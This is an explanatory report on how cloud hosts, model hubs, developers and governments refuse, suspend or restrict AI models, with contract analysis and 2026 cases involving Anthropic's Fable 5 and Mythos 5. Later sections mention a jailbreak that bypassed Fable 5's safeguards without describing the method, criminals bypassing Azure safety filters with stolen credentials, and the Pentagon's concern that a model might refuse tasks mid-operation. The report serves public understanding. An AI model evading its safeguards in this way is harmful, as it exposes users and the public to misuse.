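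Price competition helps smaller customers most. Many hosts, including the big clouds, offer the same open-weight models. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports that Bedrock offered 18 managed open-weight models and that Google's platform had added the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the model is identical, hosts can compete only on price, speed and reliability, and customers lose little by moving. Savings on rented chips are less dependable. Amazon cut prices for some Nvidia servers by up to 45 per cent in June 2025, then raised the price of reserving blocks of them by about 15 per cent in January 2026.

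Switching clouds costs more in labour than in data transfer fees. At Amazon's list prices, which start at 9 cents a gigabyte and fall to 5 cents for large volumes, sending out a 600-gigabyte model costs about $54, and sending out 1,000 terabytes of data costs roughly $54,000. Since 2024 the big three cloud providers have waived the charge for customers who leave altogether. But engineers have to replace services that exist on only one cloud, rewrite software tuned for one type of chip, and repeat security checks, while the legal team negotiates a new contract. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switch each year. Anthropic would also still owe Amazon its minimum spend of $110 billion if it chose to leave.

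### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for $12.93 billion. The hub holds more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The deal would make the leading supplier of AI chips the owner of the main source of open-weight models. Nvidia also has stakes in CoreWeave, Lambda, Anthropic and OpenAI.

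Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Nvidia's filing of 17 November still described an agreement to acquire the company, and Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. That report, from Reuters, cites two people who said Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and may lead to nothing.

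Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in a blog post that the hub would support models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had previously turned down $500 million from Nvidia and called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), so somebody else will have to keep the promise. A blog post also protects developers much less than a contract or a regulator's condition would.

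Nvidia seems unlikely to ban models built for rival chips outright, because a ban would drive developers to other hubs and provoke regulators, who are already asking questions. It could more easily favour its own hardware in small ways, for instance by making its chips the default when users deploy models or by fixing faults on other chips more slowly. Users could still choose other chips, and outsiders would find the bias hard to prove.

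### Every route to Claude

Claude is a useful test of how much one cloud provider can block, because Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private but sells access through many channels. Customers can use Anthropic's website and apps or connect their own software to its API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their model platforms. Gateways such as OpenRouter resell it, data companies such as Snowflake and Databricks include it in their services, and many other products use it, including Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

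Suppose Amazon withdraws. It might only stop selling Claude on Bedrock, or it might also stop renting computers to Anthropic.

| Route | Amazon stops selling Claude | Amazon also stops renting to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website and apps | Unaffected | Open, probably with tighter limits |
| Anthropic's API | Unaffected | Open, probably with tighter limits |
| Amazon Bedrock | Closed | Closed |
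| Google Cloud | Unaffected | Open |
| Microsoft's platform | Unaffected | Open |
| Gateways, data companies and other products | Open if they can buy Claude elsewhere | Open if they can buy Claude elsewhere |

In either case, only one route is certain to close. But Anthropic called AWS its main provider for training and "mission-critical workloads" when it signed its April deal with Amazon, so a complete break with Amazon would probably cause outages, then rationing while Anthropic moved the work. If Google withdrew, the damage would be similar, and the Claude app could also disappear from Google's Android app store. Anthropic would lose the least compute if Microsoft withdrew, though Claude might also disappear from GitHub Copilot.

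A customer may be unable to switch to another provider of the same AI model even when one is available. For example, a hospital may have approved only Amazon to handle patient data, and its lawyers could need months to approve buying Claude directly from Anthropic. Claude would still be legal and technically available to the hospital, which would lack only a contract. ITPro cites a poll in which 47 per cent of 500 American executives said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. Zapier, which ran the poll, sells software that connects many vendors' products and so has an interest in that answer.

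### How many firms would have to refuse?

Anthropic would be unable to deploy Claude only if Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and any smaller hosts it uses all refused to host it. These companies compete with one another, so they are unlikely to refuse together unless a government pushes them to or they share some serious concern. A refusal by Amazon or Google alone would still hurt Anthropic badly for months. OpenAI is in much the same position with its own suppliers. Google and SpaceX run their models on their own chips and don't depend on an outside cloud provider.

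Claude would keep running if Nvidia refused to sell chips, because it also runs on chips designed by Google and Amazon, and the chips already installed would still work. But TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the main chips of all three designers. If it stopped, existing systems would continue to run, but hardly any developer could add computing capacity.

How much a start-up depends on these companies varies with the model it uses. Anthropic can, by itself, cut off a start-up that builds on Claude. If the start-up buys Claude only through Bedrock, Amazon can also interrupt its service for days or weeks by closing its account. A start-up that uses an open-weight model can choose among dozens of hosts, and they are very unlikely to all refuse it unless the law requires them to.

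A university group that has downloaded an open-weight model and has a server large enough to run it can keep using it without any company's agreement. Few groups have such a server for the largest models. The rest depend on a shared university cluster or on the one cloud provider their finance office has approved. If that provider refuses them, they may wait a whole term for permission to use another.

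## On what grounds do providers refuse or remove AI systems today?

The big cloud companies' standard contracts let them drop almost any customer at short notice. They rarely seem to do so because an AI system is dangerous. In most publicly known cases, the provider acted after embarrassing press coverage or under pressure from a business partner. Model developers have also refused customers, often because a rival owned the customer or was about to buy it.

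### Suspension, notice and appeal

A company that rents an AWS server online accepts the standard Customer Agreement, which AWS last revised in June 2026. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend a customer as soon as it has sent notice, for instance if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The liability ground is broad enough to cover an AI service that has harmed nobody but might lead to a lawsuit. AWS can keep billing during a suspension and accepts no liability for lost profits.

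The agreement also lets AWS terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders. If an official telephoned about the tenants' chatbot, AWS could apparently close the account without checking whether the official had any legal power over it.

Google's *Project suspension guidelines* require customers to fix rule violations immediately and allow Google to suspend the project if they don't. Suspension stops everything running in the project. The owner receives an email explaining how to appeal, and a 2024 version of Google's help pages promised a reply within two business days. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months.

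CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* dates from September 2021 and has no rules about AI, although AI now provides most of the company's business. It bans activities that would harm CoreWeave's reputation and conduct likely to provoke retaliation, such as an attack that floods its servers with traffic. A lawful but unpopular AI service could break this rule because its enemies attacked it. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend access to reserved chips immediately and to change the terms without notice.

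Hugging Face has to moderate model files as well as accounts. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, users must reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Users can complain about a decision by email, and Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith if they go to an outside dispute body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act.

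| Provider | Rules specific to AI | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes, for the AI services it supplies | Suspension immediately on notice; termination for any reason after 30 days | None in the suspension clause |
| Microsoft | Yes, a long code of conduct | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must suspend at once | None in the code of conduct |
| Google | General policy also covers AI agents; separate policy for generative AI | Usually a warning and a chance to fix the violation | Yes, through an online form |
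| CoreWeave, public terms | None | Immediate suspension possible | None |
| ConductAtlas on Hugging Face | Yes | Immediate action against clear violations | Email complaint, then an outside body under EU law |

### Banned uses of AI

The hyperscalers' general policies ban activities such as crime, spam and hacking. AWS's general policy, in use since 2021, has six bans and doesn't mention AI. A separate Responsible AI Policy from January 2025 applies to the AI services that AWS provides, including other developers' models. Its bans include intentional disinformation and weapons that kill without human authorisation or control.

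The Responsible AI Policy would also apply to the tenants' chatbot, because it counts legal advice among the "consequential decisions" for which a customer must assess the risks and arrange appropriate human oversight. AWS can ask the company to explain what it is doing. But if the company ran the same chatbot on an open-weight model it had copied onto an ordinary rented server, the company would probably be subject only to the 2021 policy.

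The April 2025 version of Microsoft's AI code of conduct has 21 restrictions on use. Microsoft bans erotic and romantic chatbots, systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, and imitations of politicians' voices even when the politician consents. It doesn't let state or local police in the United States use its AI services for facial recognition. Customers who break the code can lose access at Microsoft's "sole discretion".

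Many of these uses are legal in most countries. Microsoft says it designed the code to fit new regulations such as the EU's AI Act, and several of its bans closely follow the Act's, including those on social scoring and on predicting crime from personality alone. A customer in Texas therefore has to follow some European rules by contract. Microsoft is stricter on emotion recognition than the EU, whose ban covers only workplaces and schools.

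### What OpenAI negotiated with CoreWeave

Large customers can get much better terms. In May 2025 OpenAI signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which was published with redactions in a US securities filing. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI only for agreed outages, events beyond CoreWeave's control, unpaid bills or certain legal demands. These demands are a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension, or a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. If OpenAI wants to challenge a court or law enforcement order, CoreWeave must cooperate.

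CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has an acceptable use policy attached, but CoreWeave cannot terminate the contract over a breach of that policy by OpenAI or its users. Its only remedy is to make OpenAI cover the cost of third-party claims, though the contract's general cap on liability does not apply to those costs. CoreWeave also promises not to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and it may collect only operating statistics such as uptime and capacity use. If OpenAI ran a dangerous model on these machines, CoreWeave would probably not know, and it would have no right to stop OpenAI on that ground alone.

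An informal request from an official would probably not be enough for CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI either, whereas the standard AWS agreement allows suspension on such a request. The clause that comes closest to allowing it covers events beyond CoreWeave's control. These include government actions and restrictions, but only those that CoreWeave cannot reasonably get around.

CoreWeave had good reason to give up so much power, because by September 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend up to $22.4 billion with it. Other large developers may have similar protections, but most of these contracts are confidential.

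### How a model enters a cloud catalogue

Cloud companies rent out servers without reviewing the models that will run on them. On a managed model platform, the cloud company chooses which models to list, so it can refuse one without breaking any contract with a customer. The hyperscalers don't seem to publish the names of models they have turned down or their full criteria for listing models.

Two decisions by Microsoft give some idea of how it chooses which AI systems to allow. In January 2025 it listed DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, about nine days after its release and said it had put the model through safety evaluations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because of worries about data going to China and about propaganda. Hosting the model on Microsoft's servers dealt with the worry about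 data.

In July 2025, Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X the day before xAI released a new version, Grok 4. According to press reports, Microsoft kept Grok 4 in a limited preview while it ran safety tests, and made it generally available only in late September. This looks like a real safety review, though reputation must have played a part. Customers could still buy Grok 4 directly from xAI during the delay.

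Customers who use a model through a managed platform may also need contractual permission from the model's developer. Under Microsoft's *Model specific terms*, anyone who uses Grok through Microsoft also accepts xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI can enforce against the customer directly. Meta has a similar right over some of its Llama models, and companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic asks new customers to describe their intended use before they can call Claude.

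### What infrastructure companies have shut off

The best-known refusal by a cloud company was Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, and it did not involve AI. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the next night. Amazon said Parler could not effectively remove posts inciting violence, and that it had sent Parler 98 examples over several weeks. Google and Apple had just removed Parler from their app stores.

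Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host. It sued Amazon, arguing that it was owed 30 days to fix any breach. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract appeared to allow immediate suspension for a breach. The case shows how quickly a cloud company can cut off a customer when its contract allows it, though the customer may find another host.

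In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, on the ground that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The *Guardian* and two Israeli publications had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

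Microsoft relied on its own business records, including the amount of storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, and said it had not looked at the ministry's stored content. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s reporting had contributed information Microsoft couldn't obtain itself. Microsoft would probably not have acted without that reporting.

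Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from the unit had a limited effect. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre soon after the first article appeared, so it probably kept the data. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

Smaller suppliers have refused AI companies too. In December 2023 OctoML, which supplied computing for the image generator of Civitai, a model hub for AI-generated pictures, ended the relationship after press reports that some of the generated images might count as child sexual abuse material. Civitai stayed in business. The case is a rare example of a compute supplier dropping an AI service because of what it produced, although OctoML also had legal and reputational reasons.

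In November 2025, Google removed its own family of open-weight models, Gemma, from AI Studio, a Google website where people can try its models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, and anyone with a copy could keep running it.

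### How model hubs moderate

Hubs accept uploads from almost anyone and handle most problems afterwards. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository (the page that holds a model's files) opens a public discussion about it. The uploader can reply there, but the report may also draw attention to a harmful model.

GPT-4chan is probably the clearest case of a host removing a language model because of the harm it could do. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, trained the model on millions of posts from an extremist message board and let bots that used it post there without telling the board's users. In June 2022 Hugging Face first restricted downloads of the model and then disabled them completely, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

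Academic case studies of Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub, a site for sharing code, explain why such decisions are difficult. Moderators can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model is harder to judge because it can contain objectionable content and is also an open-ended tool. An image model that makes birthday cards may also make fake nudes, and a moderator can't tell by opening the file.

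Hubs have responded with licences that forbid certain uses, limits on who may download a model, automated moderation, and openly developed policies. According to the case studies, these measures are important but limited. A licence, for instance, has little effect on someone who downloads a model anonymously, intending to violate its terms.

A 2025 count by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that the gap between rules and practice can be large. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Many were meant for making sexual images, although Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people.

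Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment processors can't remove models from a hub, but they can cut off its income. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models, and users organised on Discord to copy more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger hub. This shows that one host can achieve little alone once people have downloaded the files.

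### When the model's developer refuses

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can cut off a customer without a cloud company's help. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, after SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare, more than twice the notice AWS owes an ordinary customer. Cursor also offers models from other developers, so losing OpenAI's would make it less attractive but would not shut it down.

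In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf regained access after the purchase fell through and a different company bought it. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken a term against using it to build competing services. It still allowed OpenAI to test Claude for benchmarking and safety comparisons.

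Anthropic's refusal to serve many Chinese-owned companies is harder to classify than these commercial decisions. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it excludes a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that the Chinese state could compel such firms to share data or help its military, and that they could use Claude's answers to train rival models.

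Anthropic's rule was stricter than US law, which did not generally forbid such sales at the time. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which makes a purely commercial motive unlikely. But keeping Claude's answers away from Chinese competitors also protects Anthropic's business. Chinese developers saw an opportunity, and Zhipu offered Claude users free use of its own model if they switched.

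A developer's refusal usually affects a customer more than a cloud company's, because it may cut off access to the model through every provider at once. The customer then has to switch models, and a coding tool that does so may lose the users who came for Claude.

### Detecting misuse and checking identity

Providers can enforce a rule only if they find out that somebody has broken it. They find out more on managed platforms, where requests pass through their software. Microsoft reserves the right to run programs that automatically classify content to spot violations of its AI rules. Researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed in 2020 that providers look for warning signs in usage patterns. For example, a face-recognition customer that sends a constant stream of images with thousands of different faces may be running a surveillance system. An airport with a lawful contract might produce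 the same pattern, so the provider would have to ask the customer about its use.

Some misuse comes from people who aren't customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safety filters and selling access to others. Checking customers' identities would not have caught these people, because the stolen accounts belonged to genuine businesses.

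Providers' written terms require little proof of identity. AWS customers need a valid email address and form of payment to open an account. CoreWeave's public policy bans customers from hiding their identity, but the company has no obligation to investigate violations. Customers also declare that they are not on US sanctions lists. Providers may check more than their terms require, particularly before large orders, when they want to know whether the customer can pay.

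There seems to be no public audit of whether companies that rent out AI chips check who their customers are. An auditor could run a basic test cheaply by trying to rent chips from several dozen providers with invented details and recording which ones ask for documents. Until somebody does this, claims that identity checks are strict or lax rest on anecdotes.

### How often is safety the reason?

The hyperscalers do not appear to publish how many AI customers they have refused or suspended, or why, so nobody outside the companies can say how often cloud providers block AI systems on safety grounds. Amazon said in its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders that AWS had turned down customers whose proposed uses of machine learning would break its policy, but it gave no figures in that passage. Most ordinary suspensions probably concern unpaid bills, fraud, spam or hacked accounts, since any large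 hosting company deals with these every day.

Few of the public cases are primarily about what an AI system might do to people. GPT-4chan is an exception, and Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 is probably another. The OctoML and Israeli unit cases involved serious harm to people, but in both the supplier acted only after the press exposed its role. Payment companies prompted Civitai's ban, and the Cursor and Windsurf refusals were about competition. These cases are a poor sample, because they come mainly from press coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about a dispute between two famous companies than about a quiet refusal.

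No hyperscaler is known to have shut down another company's widely used AI service since 2025 after deciding for itself that the service was unsafe. Shutting down Anthropic or OpenAI would be expensive for a provider, and shutting down a small customer might never become public. Providers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing yearly totals of the AI accounts they refuse or suspend, sorted by reason, without naming customers. Anthropic already publishes how many accounts it bans, which suggests the idea is practical, but its count of banned users doesn't show how often a cloud company turns away a whole AI service.

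## Who decided when Anthropic's models were restricted in 2026?

Federal officials, not cloud companies, restricted Anthropic's models twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon barred Claude from defence work, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling it to other customers. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers within five hours. Amazon had supplied the information that led to the June order.

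### The Pentagon's two designations

The March dispute began as a contract negotiation. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. Six months later, it insisted on using the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

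On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its models. The administration also told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services to the Pentagon, so if they had taken this instruction literally, they would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic and drop Claude from their platforms.

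The formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's own purchasing, and section 4713 of Title 41 is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Under section 4713, Hegseth found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure would do. He also cited an urgent national security interest that required immediate action. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received Hegseth's determination only on 19 March, more than two weeks after he signed it.

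Amazon, Google and Microsoft read the designation as covering only defence work and kept Claude available to other customers. According to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department largely agreed, conceding in the California lawsuit that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. It also accepted that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon could forbid this by other means.

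Amazon and Google both made large new deals with Anthropic in April, a month after the designation.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, because the two laws send disputes to different places.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Decision or step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocks the section 3252 designation while the case continues |
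| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to pause the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | District court | Strikes down the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic | Asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | Trump administration | Opposes a rehearing |

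In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, not a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also held that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public views. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude.

Section 4713 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that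 Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic objects that this reading turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It has a point, since almost every software company decides what its product will refuse to do. The Pentagon also has a reasonable worry that a model could refuse a task in the middle of an operation, which would be a problem whatever its maker's motives. That worry is a reason for the Pentagon to buy something else, but a weaker reason to ban contractors from using Claude where a refusal would do little harm.

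By 20 November the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

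If the cloud providers hosting Claude had dropped Anthropic out of caution, a purchasing rule would have worked as a general ban on Claude with no statute behind it. They had strong commercial reasons not to, since Anthropic was one of their largest customers and Amazon and Google had invested in it. The providers helped keep Claude available in civilian markets, but they did so within a narrow reading of the law that the Justice Department soon accepted. Whether they would have defied an explicit order to stop hosting Claude was never tested.

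### Three days on the market

The June restriction concerned two versions of one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. No US law required approval for either release.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases both models | Its own decision |
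| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers | Find a way around Fable 5's safeguards and tell Anthropic | None needed |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive | Tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | None, an informal conversation |
| 12 June | Trump administration | Demands that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models | No legal power reported |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Requires a licence before any foreigner gets access | Export control law |
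| 12 June, by 10 pm | Anthropic | Shuts both models off for all customers | Its own choice of how to comply |
| 12 June onwards | Cloud platforms and gateways | Remove the models | Anthropic's request, or the directive |
| 26 June | Lutnick | Lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Export control law |
| 30 June | Lutnick | Withdraws the licence requirement for both models | Export control law |
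| 1 July | Anthropic, then its hosts | Restore Fable 5 | Contract |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first few days, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Two sources familiar with Amazon said Jassy was on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else when he brought up the jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards). The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat that AI-assisted hacking posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent about Fable 5 but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. This version, in which the crackdown started almost by accident, comes from Amazon's side.

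Some officials wanted to act before Jassy called. The *Washington Post* reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecoms customer when the government asked. The affair still damaged trust, and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time.

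On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that nobody in government had previously described the export of Fable 5 as a security threat. The administration says Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Politico* reported that officials asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If that report is right, this is the closest thing to a test of what happens when an AI developer turns down an informal request from Washington, although the model was already on sale. Two weeks later, after seeing the result, OpenAI agreed to a similar request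 about GPT-5.6.

### What the directive required

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or consult anyone outside the government. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed this letter and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

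Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to a passage of Lutnick's letter quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, for example, a Canadian programmer in Seattle. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

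Anthropic could have kept both models open to Americans without breaking this rule, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking account holders' identities would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, points out that companies connect models to internal tools, automated agents and coding software. A foreign employee of an American bank might therefore be using Fable 5 without having an account or knowing which model the software uses.

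American users were still legally allowed to use Fable 5 but no longer had a willing supplier. A government rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because the company did not already know each user's nationality. A developer that did could have obeyed the same letter and kept much of its business, so identity checks might be worth more to AI companies than their cost suggests. They would also make it much easier for governments to decide who may use a model.

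### Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry and Vercel

Amazon told Bedrock customers in a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the directive. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site IsDown, reproduces the notice. Anthropic needed Amazon's help because Bedrock customers get the model through their Amazon accounts, and Amazon could technically have left the service running. But Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic, which owned the model and wanted it taken down. A host that kept serving Fable 5 to foreigners after learning of the letter would also have taken a serious legal risk.

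Anthropic's models became unavailable on Microsoft's services in the same way, according to The State of AI, an industry newsletter. There is less detail on Google Cloud, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists it with AWS and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's model platform, among the platforms where access had to be restored.

Vercel runs a gateway that resells AI models to software developers. Its *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* attributes the suspension to the government's directive and says the company did not know if or when the model would return. Vercel had little choice, since a gateway can't resell a model that no provider is supplying.

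Customers could keep using every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8. Paid contracts did not protect access to Fable 5, and business customers lost it at the same moment as free users. Blocking Claude through its hosts would have required every host to refuse to offer it, but one letter to the developer was enough to block these two models. None of the hosts had to judge whether Fable 5 was dangerous, and there is no sign that any did when removing it.

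### The return and what Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had stalled by the next day, and officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no such safeguards exist for any current model.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. He dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to his letter, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so each organisation's access depended on a Cabinet secretary's continuing approval. This was much closer to a licensing system than anything in Trump's executive order of 2 June. The model with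 fewer safeguards came back first, while the public version remained blocked. That makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could choose a hundred organisations but couldn't vet the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own website, apps and API on 1 July. The same day, Vercel restored access (Zheng, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, 2026) and the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod got answers from the model through Amazon (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft customers got it back soon afterwards.

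Anthropic had made one technical change. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says this blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and some users complained that Fable 5 was worse than before.

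The company also made four promises about its future dealings with the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
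- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic presents these as commitments that build on nearly two years of existing cooperation, but some of them look like conditions for getting the models back. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick granted the exemption and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The public can't tell which promises officials demanded and which Anthropic offered. It is also unclear what would happen if the company broke one, though Lutnick could presumably restrict the models again by letter.

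### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

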